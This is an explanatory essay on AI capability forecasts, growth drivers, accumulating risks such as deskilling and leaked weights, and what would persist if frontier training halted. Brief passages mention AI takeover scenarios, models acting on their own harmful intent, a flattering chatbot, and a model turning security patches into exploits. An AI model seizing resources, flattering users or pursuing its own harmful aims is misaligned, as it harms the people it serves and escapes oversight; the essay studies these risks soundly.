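### Exponential or S-curve?

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which steepens and then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's turning point is 6 June 2025, after which each year's gain in hours is smaller than the last.

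The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizons, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Mean squared error in the horizons counts a 10% miss on a three-hour horizon 3,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a three-minute one, so a handful of recent models largely determine the result.

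They also offer an explanation of why growth might level off. Their second model treats capability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The base is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and it improves with more data and larger models. The base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. When these curves are fitted to METR's results, the base passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. A series of inventions can therefore look like a single smooth trend, but only while new inventions keep arriving.

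Early data cannot separate the two shapes, for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear. Suppose an S-curve and an exponential start out together, and the S-curve still has n doublings to go, at the original pace, before its turning point. Then:

S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(−n))

The S-curve is only 11% below the exponential three doublings before the turning point (21 months at METR's original pace), and 50% below it at the turning point. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so even a 50% shortfall would be hard to detect in one model's result.

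Forecasters can't reliably estimate the ceiling from early data either, because an S-curve with a ceiling ten times as high and a turning point about 23 months later would look almost the same early on. METR gives this problem and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons for not fitting an S-curve.

The simple curve from Ge and colleagues put the turning point around June 2025, and results from later models show that this was wrong. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point. The best models at that time had horizons of one and a half to two hours in the data that Ge and colleagues used, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the bottom of its interval is above five. METR's newer tasks raise some scores, including GPT-5's by 55%, but that is too little to explain the gap. In June,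 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not find an upper limit to its abilities, and judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

The two-technology model is harder to test because its forecast differs from METR's exponential only after about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were too low before then. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of just under three hours would have given about six hours by July, half of what Opus 4.6 had achieved in February. METR's November results show no sign of the levelling off that the two-technology model predicted after July, but they cover only a few months of that period. Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue. They could be right that growth depends on new inventions, even though their dates were too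 early.

### What drives the growth

If different causes produce the trend, a forecaster has to ask whether each can continue. One cause is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and their central estimate implies that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Each further gain of that size therefore costs ten times as much as the one before, unless compute gets cheaper.

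Better methods are another cause. Each year they cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six, although the study's range runs from no reduction to a factor of 50. With compute held constant, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units. On these figures, the remaining 0.25 units would require about 4.5 times as much compute every year.

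Better chips can provide part of that increase, but the rest has to come from higher spending. If chips provided a third more computation per dollar each year, spending would still have to grow 3.4-fold a year. Revenue has recently grown about that fast or faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026.

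Growth like that cannot last long. An industry with $50 billion in annual revenue that grew eightfold each year for three years would take in about $26 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the world economy. But progress could continue even if compute stopped growing. At 0.3 units a year, time horizons would still double about every seven and a half months, close to METR's original trend. That estimate may be too optimistic, since researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

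AI's help with research could have the opposite effect. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. And faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that researchers were waiting for code. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

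METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the help more directly by randomly assigning people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI, but it is better evidence than asking staff how much faster they feel. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because earlier research had shown that people judge such effects badly.

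### Is progress already accelerating?

In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. The scores of public models alone could also be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after.

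Records of work inside companies show shorter time horizons than METR's chart implies. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

Both findings could be accurate, because real research is messier than METR's tasks. Models could be improving twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a much smaller speedup on messy ones. The ratio for Google also doesn't measure the rate of progress, so it can't show whether AI is speeding up research there.

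METR is an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, so its finding carries more weight than a company's description of itself. But readers cannot check the evidence Anthropic removed, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Short accelerations are also easy to mistake for lasting ones. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

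The frontier depends more on the fastest company than on the average one. Extrapolating from a doubling time of 3.6 months will produce dates that are too late if Anthropic's AI research keeps speeding up further AI research, and too early if the recent gains came from one large increase in compute. A range of dates based on several doubling times would show this disagreement, which a single date hides.

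The evidence of rapid progress is strongest for tasks with checkable answers. Companies improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this training is harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

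### From a higher score to damage

Forecasting harm from AI takes more than a correct forecast of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes what AI can do from whether people deploy it and how society changes as a result. It recommends judging a new capability by whether it alters existing risks, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

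For deliberate attacks, the expected number of successes is roughly:

people who intend harm × share with access × chance that the model completes the attack × chance that defences fail

Suppose 1,000 people want to attack hospitals' computers, 10% can get a suitable model, the model completes the attack half the time, and defences fail in 4% of those cases. Two attacks would then succeed. A perfect model would raise this to four if nothing else changed. If that model also found flaws that defenders had missed, so that defences failed 20% of the time, the total would be 20. If defenders used the same model to repair their systems first, and defences failed only 1% of the time, the total would be one.

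Reliability matters most when an attack has many steps. A model that completes each of ten steps 80% of the time completes all ten only about 11% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time. An attacker can try again after a failure, but retrying helps only with tasks the model completes some of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

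Companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use and may restrict who can use others, so access can lag behind capability. This delays misuse by outsiders but does not prevent harm from a model operating inside the company. Harmful intent could also come from a model itself, in which case forecasters could learn little about the risk from the number of people who want to cause damage.

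Slow harms may involve no attacker, and a better model can make them worse. For example, a hospital might use AI to make 1,000 diagnoses a month, of which 100 are wrong. If doctors check its work carefully and catch 90 of the errors, 10 reach patients. A later model might make only 20 errors, but if the doctors have come to trust it and catch just 4, then 16 errors reach patients, even though the model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 98%.

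## What accumulates in AI development and what does not

The hospital's better model did more harm because the doctors had stopped checking its work. This is an accumulating risk if their vigilance falls year after year and takes years to rebuild. If it returns within a week of someone switching the model off, the hospital has a bad habit but not an accumulating risk.

The same questions apply to anything that people say is accumulating in AI: what adds to it, what reduces it, how people could measure it, and whether they could reverse it. Some of these things, such as unpatched software flaws, are harmful in themselves. For others, such as chips, the harm depends on who uses them and for what.

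### Know-how, chips and copies of models

Published know-how comes closest to a stock that only grows, because researchers keep describing new training methods and nobody can unpublish a paper that thousands of people have read. But know-how also includes unwritten skills, which can be lost. When the United States set out to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads in the 2000s, engineers could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, because their predecessors had kept few records and most had retired or left. Recreating it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. AI know-how is less fragile, because much of it exists as code that anyone can run. The compute needed to reach a given capability, which falls as methods improve, is a better measure of AI know-how than the number of papers, since most papers change little.

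Chips drop out of use as they wear out and become obsolete. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* data collection, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips when the database launched. That total includes chips that have since failed.

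Nobody knows how quickly AI chips fail. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports that technical analyses put their useful life at one to three years. The blogger Sean Goedecke points to evidence of longer lives, including a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%, and reports that Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years.

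This dispute over chip lifespan hardly affects the size of the stock while sales keep growing at the present pace. With 2.5-fold growth each year, the past three years account for about 94% of all computing power ever sold, so scrapping everything older would remove only about 6%. Lifespan would matter far more if sales stopped. If chips last three years, all would be gone within three years of the last sale, but if 9% fail each year, about half would still be working after seven.

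Chips can also lose their value while they still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a chip becomes uneconomical once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. An analyst in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* estimates that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. For safety, this loss of value reduces the stock of usable computing power less than physical failure does, because a chip that sells for a tenth of its original price can do the same calculations as before, and more people can afford it.

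A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but too many people already had copies for this to contain the leak. Each release or leak adds to the stock of weights in circulation. People can delete their copies, but nobody can confirm that everyone has. Download counts only roughly measure how many copies exist, because they include repeat downloads and miss privately shared copies.

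Released models fall behind newer ones, but this reduces some dangers more than others. In computer security, defenders with newer models can find and fix the flaws that an old model can exploit. The human body cannot be updated like software, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2036 unless vaccines or controls on laboratory supplies had improved. Users can also make an old model more capable by training it further or connecting it to better tools.

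### Software flaws

An AI model that finds a flaw in a program does not create it. The flaw may have been there for twenty years, and finding it is the first step towards fixing it. Discovery adds to a different stock, the flaws that somebody knows about and nobody has fixed. When discoveries and repairs are in balance:

backlog = flaws found per month × average months to fix one

If researchers find 100 flaws a month and each takes three months to fix, the backlog is about 300. If AI raises the number of discoveries to 1,000 a month and repairs take as long as before, the backlog grows to 3,000. But if AI also helps programmers fix each flaw in a week, the backlog is about 230, lower than the original 300.

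A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Microsoft released one for a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals. Some old routers and medical devices never receive patches at all, so their flaws remain until people throw the devices away.

The main public register of software flaws added about 29,000 entries in 2023 and 40,000 in 2024. The increase doesn't show that software became less safe, because people may have searched harder, and the register doesn't record how many computers remain unpatched. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a thorough search could find nearly all of them. But new programs bring new flaws, and AI helps people write more programs. Whether the danger accumulates depends on how quickly people repair flaws compared with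 how quickly attackers learn of them.

### Lost skill

Skill is a stock, and the harm comes from running it down. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and work, treats knowledge and judgement as something people can renew or deplete. Experienced people may lose a skill they no longer practise (deskilling), and beginners who let AI do the work may never acquire it. The loss among beginners could go unnoticed for longer. If careers in a profession last 40 years, about one member in forty retires each year, so even if no newcomer learned the skill, about three-quarters of the profession would still have it after ten years.

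The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after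 the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors might have hurried the withdrawal of the camera, which is when they look for growths. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, that it did not report how long withdrawal took. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain both this low rate and the fall, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

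*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, also objects that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This is only partly convincing. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall at all, which supports the objection. But the number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which matches the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm that drop.

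A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether any loss persists after doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. The odds ratio, where 1 means no change, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

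Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the AI is gone. In that case the Polish doctors lost attention rather than ability, and would recover quickly. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though it covered only six of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

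Experiments outside medicine show that people can do worse after losing access to AI, but most measure the effect within minutes or weeks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant, those who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such results do not establish durable skill loss. People who have just lost a helpful tool may do worse because they are annoyed rather than less able.

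A few trials followed people for longer, and they suggest that the way people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several:

- In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, a tutor based on GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam.
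- In a trial with 120 people, those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.
- In a trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later.

Fan concludes that no finding supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show what people do with AI but not what they can do without it. Skill loss is under-measured, since a society could lose a skill while every record of its output improved. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build skill with AI, observes that losing routine skills looks benign if AI is always available and reliable. The loss becomes dangerous where people have to take over from a failing system or notice that its answer is wrong.

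### Small disruptions and sudden collapse

The stocks may be more dangerous together than separately. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out an accumulative hypothesis, in which many ordinary AI systems each damage some part of the economy, politics or security. The damage spreads and gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with the more conventional decisive hypothesis, in which a single system that can reach almost everything at once causes an abrupt catastrophe. For example, a superintelligence might seize the world's resources in pursuit of some goal.

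Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals control networks of household devices. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

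The scenario shows how such a collapse could unfold, but its trigger is too large to test the hypothesis, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. In a better illustration, an ordinary shock, such as a regional blackout or a disputed election, would destroy a society that would have survived it twenty years earlier.

The hypothesis also depends on the disruptions adding up. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, but carbon dioxide builds up in a single atmospheric stock that scientists can measure. Lost jobs, fake videos and hacked refrigerators have no common unit, so they could add up only by weakening something they all affect, such as people's trust in institutions or the capacity of courts and governments to cope. Surveys measure trust, but they don't show how much of a decline is due to AI. The share of Americans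 who trust the federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to around 20% in the early 2020s, and nearly all of that fall came before the public had chatbots.

There is better evidence that disruptions can interact. In January 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. Text had become so easy to generate that it made software harder to repair. Interactions can also help. The same project had fixed dozens of genuine faults that a researcher found with AI tools.

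The most important premise concerns recovery between disruptions. Suppose a society's resilience stands at 100, each disruption removes 10, and repairs restore 2 a month. If disruptions come every six months, the society recovers fully each time and nothing accumulates, but if they come every four months, it loses a net 2 each time and its resilience runs out after about fifteen years. Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for self-correction to weaken as well. If repairs slow in proportion to the resilience that remains, disruptions every four months exhaust it in about six years. With disruptions every six months, a society at 100 still recovers, but one that an unrelated shock has reduced to 85 keeps declining.

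Kasirzadeh's graph of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, but the overall decline is an assumption and not a measurement. The paper cites the COVID-19 pandemic to show how quickly a crisis spreads through a connected world. The pandemic is also evidence of recovery, because the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 but was larger in 2021 than in 2019. Some losses lasted longer, including schoolchildren's missed learning, so one part of a society can recover while another does not.

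Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) gives a reason why recovery from AI disruptions might be harder. Current AI agents are unreliable. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but right five times in a row only 29% of the time. Skorburg thinks this makes an AI takeover unlikely for now. Unreliability also leads organisations to rebuild their work to suit the agents, and Skorburg worries most when these handovers are hard to reverse. A company that has dismissed its tax accountants and redesigned its records for AI, for example, would have to rehire staff and convert its records to return to the old arrangement.

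Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds and the probability of collapse to future research, and sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that collapse is likely. There is evidence for some of the proposed steps toward collapse, such as overloaded institutions, but none yet that AI has caused a lasting decline in resilience.

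### Why a build-up could go unnoticed

A lack of evidence for a harm is less reassuring when the harm would be hard to detect. Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments underestimate harms that develop over repeated use because they prioritize vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this trajectory neglect.

Their explanation starts with salience. People can picture an engineered pandemic, and an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow change in someone's confidence leaves no such trace. Such a change is also hard to attribute to AI because other things change at the same time, as they did in the Polish clinics. To measure it, researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly. The Polish study was possible only because doctors already recorded what they found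 and the AI was off on some days, which gave researchers figures to compare.

Li and colleagues draw on research into social media, where every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed shows a user only one point of view. In one study they cite, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. In another, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. Chatbots might create a tighter loop between what users say and what they see next. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a reply to a user's latest objection, remember the objection in the next session and use it when the topic changes from work to marriage.

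This is a reason to investigate, but Li and colleagues say it does not show that repeated use of AI is harmful. The experiments they cite had mixed results. One found that three weeks with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Another assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effects. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but their problems may have led them to use it more.

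The explanation of why gradual harms are hard to see is stronger than the argument that they get too little attention, because nobody yet has good estimates of how much harm they are likely to do.

### Defences accumulate too

People respond to new dangers, and their responses can accumulate just as the dangers do. American road deaths per mile driven fell by more than 90% during the twentieth century, as the benefits of seat belts, safer roads and drink-driving laws added up. This kind of adaptation reduces many of the stocks above, so forecasts that omit it will overstate the harm.

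Correction can work quickly. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to new submissions after receiving hundreds of stories written by AI. It reopened the following month with new ways of filtering them. Habits can change too. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with AI assistants, found that people handed over less of their thinking when they received feedback on how they had been using AI and what it meant for their own practice. Riva and colleagues describe tools that deliberately slow users down before they accept an AI's advice. These tools reduced overreliance, but users liked them less, so companies competing for customers may have little reason to adopt them.

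Adaptation depends on someone noticing the problem. *Clarkesworld*'s editors could see the fake stories in their inbox, but members of a profession whose beginners are failing to learn may see only that the work is getting faster. The reasons Li and colleagues give for the neglect of gradual harms are therefore also reasons to expect weaker defences against them. Defences also need upkeep, because a filter that catches this year's fake stories may miss next year's.

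| Candidate | Adds to it | Drains it | How to measure it | Reversible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published know-how | Papers, shared code | Forgetting, obsolescence | Compute needed for a given capability | Hardly | Accumulates |
| Chips | Sales | Wear, obsolescence | Sales minus retirements | Yes, over several years | Accumulates while sales outpace wear |
| Released weights | Releases, leaks | Deletion, which nobody can verify | Downloads, roughly | No | Copies accumulate; the danger depends on defences |
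| Known but unfixed software flaws | Discovery | Patches that people install | Backlog and time to fix | Mostly | Accumulates only if repair lags |
| Dependence and lost skill | Disuse, beginners who never learn | Practice, training | Tests without AI | Often, but slowly if a generation never learned | Plausible; evidence of lasting loss is weak |
| Wear on institutions | Overload, fraud, distrust | Reform, new rules and filters | No agreed measure | Varies | Possible, but nobody has measured AI's share |

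## What would continue if AI development stopped

Climate change is the standard example of inertia, but people often misplace the inertia by assuming that carbon dioxide already in the air would keep warming the planet for decades after emissions stopped. Matthews (2023), in *How much additional global warming should we expect from past CO2 emissions?*, traces this belief partly to experiments that the IPCC reported in 2007. Modellers held greenhouse gas concentrations at their 2000 levels, and the simulated Earth warmed by about another 0.5°C over a century. But these experiments did not show what would happen if emissions stopped. Holding the carbon dioxide level steady would require continued emissions, because land and oceans absorb more than half of what people emit each year.

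When modellers set emissions to zero instead, two lags roughly cancelled out. The ocean goes on absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the surface, but it absorbs less and less heat, which warms the surface. Palazzo Corner, Siegert and colleagues (2023) report in *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* that the IPCC's best estimate of further warming is zero. If the world had already warmed by about 2°C, its temperature would probably change by less than 0.3°C in either direction over the next 50 years. The change over longer periods is less certain. In the model used in *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, temperatures barely change for the first century and then slowly rise, probably because thawing permafrost releases carbon.

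Committed harm is the harm still to come from what people have already done. Even if the climate stopped warming, temperatures would stay high, so heatwaves would keep killing people, and the sea would keep rising as the deep ocean warmed and ice sheets melted. For each degree of warming, Palazzo Corner and colleagues expect the sea to rise about 0.6 metres after a century and 4 metres after 2,000 years. For 1.5°C of warming, that is about 0.9 metres after a century and 6 metres after 2,000 years.

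The slowness of replacing power plants and changing institutions adds far more to future warming. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment in use in 2018 would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if people ran them for as long and as hard as in the past. That was more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes the world could then emit and still have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* (Smith, Forster and colleagues, 2019) gives a more hopeful estimate, a 64% chance of staying below 1.5°C if owners retired such equipment at the end of its design life. Estimates like these depend heavily on assumed lifetimes, and in Tong and colleagues' calculation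 a difference of five years changes the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes.

The remaining budget has since shrunk to 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Fossil fuels now produce about 38 billion tonnes a year. Even if the equipment that existed in 2018 had produced all of these emissions for eight years, it would still have about 350 billion tonnes left to emit, more than twice the remaining budget. People can prevent these emissions by cancelling planned coal plants and closing existing ones early, as *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* points out, but they cannot stop the deep ocean from warming.

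### If frontier training stopped tomorrow

AI has little physical inertia, because a model does nothing unless a computer is running it. Its inertia comes mainly from people, as with power plants. If every developer stopped training models more capable than today's best tomorrow and the halt held, people could still use existing models, and developers behind the frontier could keep training until they caught up.

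The abilities of the best models would stop growing almost at once, because that growth has depended on ever-larger training runs. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train models doubles every six months, so two more years at that pace would require 16 times as much. Without that increase in compute, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would stay close to the 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* in November. The record might still rise if companies released models they had already trained.

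Adoption of existing AI would continue for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (October 2025) put adoption at no more than a quarter, even among information-technology companies. The obstacles included a shortage of skilled staff, unsuitable computer systems, legal questions and companies' fear of undercutting their own products. A halt would not remove them, but managers might find it easier to plan around a model that won't be out of date in six months. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline on how comparable technologies spread in the past, but warns that data on AI's early effects are limited.

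Wider adoption can multiply harm without any new model. Suppose AI lets 16 wrong diagnoses a month reach patients at each hospital that uses it. If the number of these hospitals grows from 250 to 750, the monthly total rises from 4,000 to 12,000.

People would also find new uses for the models they had. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model could do this before anyone ran the test, and a halt would not stop people from discovering other such abilities. Defenders could discover them too, and the obvious remedy in this case is to deliver updates faster.

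Having existing models use more computation on each answer would probably add less. The Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which do this, score only 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than the standard versions in Epoch AI's data. That difference is too small to distinguish from measurement error, and smaller than the gain from a month of recent progress. Better tools and new ways of combining models might add more, but a general benchmark may not capture those gains.

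The cost of a given capability would keep falling for a while. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. Developers could keep improving small models under the halt, as long as those models did not surpass the frontier. A ban on all training would stop most of this work, and costs would then fall only through cheaper chips and more efficient software for running models. Companies could also use their training chips to serve more customers, and they would probably find buyers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

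### How quickly others would catch up

Developers behind the frontier would close most of the gap within a year if they kept up their recent pace. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers measure their lag as the time since a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, first matched the score of today's best open model. If the lag is four months, open models will match today's frontier in about four months, provided their developers keep up the pace.

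Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary with what researchers test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate it at six to seven months, and the UK government's AI safety institute reached a similar figure, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to general ability.

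| What researchers measured | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity (UK institute, via Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Comparison with earlier frontier scores (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
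| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | undated | 8 to 10 months |

If the halt began today, open-weight models would match the public frontier between about March and October 2027. It could take longer, because open-weight developers learn from leading companies' new models and would have no more of them to copy. Matching unreleased models would also take longer. Once an open model reached the public frontier, governments could no longer control that level of ability by restricting a few companies. They would therefore have less than a year to prepare for models as capable as today's best closed ones to be available to everyone.

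### Sunk money, competition and lock-in

Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Since that money is already spent, owners of the chips it bought will keep using them as long as they earn enough to cover their running costs, as owners of coal plants do.

AI hardware wears out much sooner than a coal plant, though, and equipment that wears out sooner commits people to much less. Tong and colleagues found that industry and road transport emitted about the same amount each year, but vehicles last only about a third as long as industrial equipment. Existing industrial equipment was due to emit 162 billion tonnes, while all transport was due to emit 64 billion. Computing power would likewise shrink within years if nobody replaced worn-out chips. Data-centre buildings, power connections and debts last longer, and lenders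 who expected the industry to grow would have a strong reason to oppose the halt.

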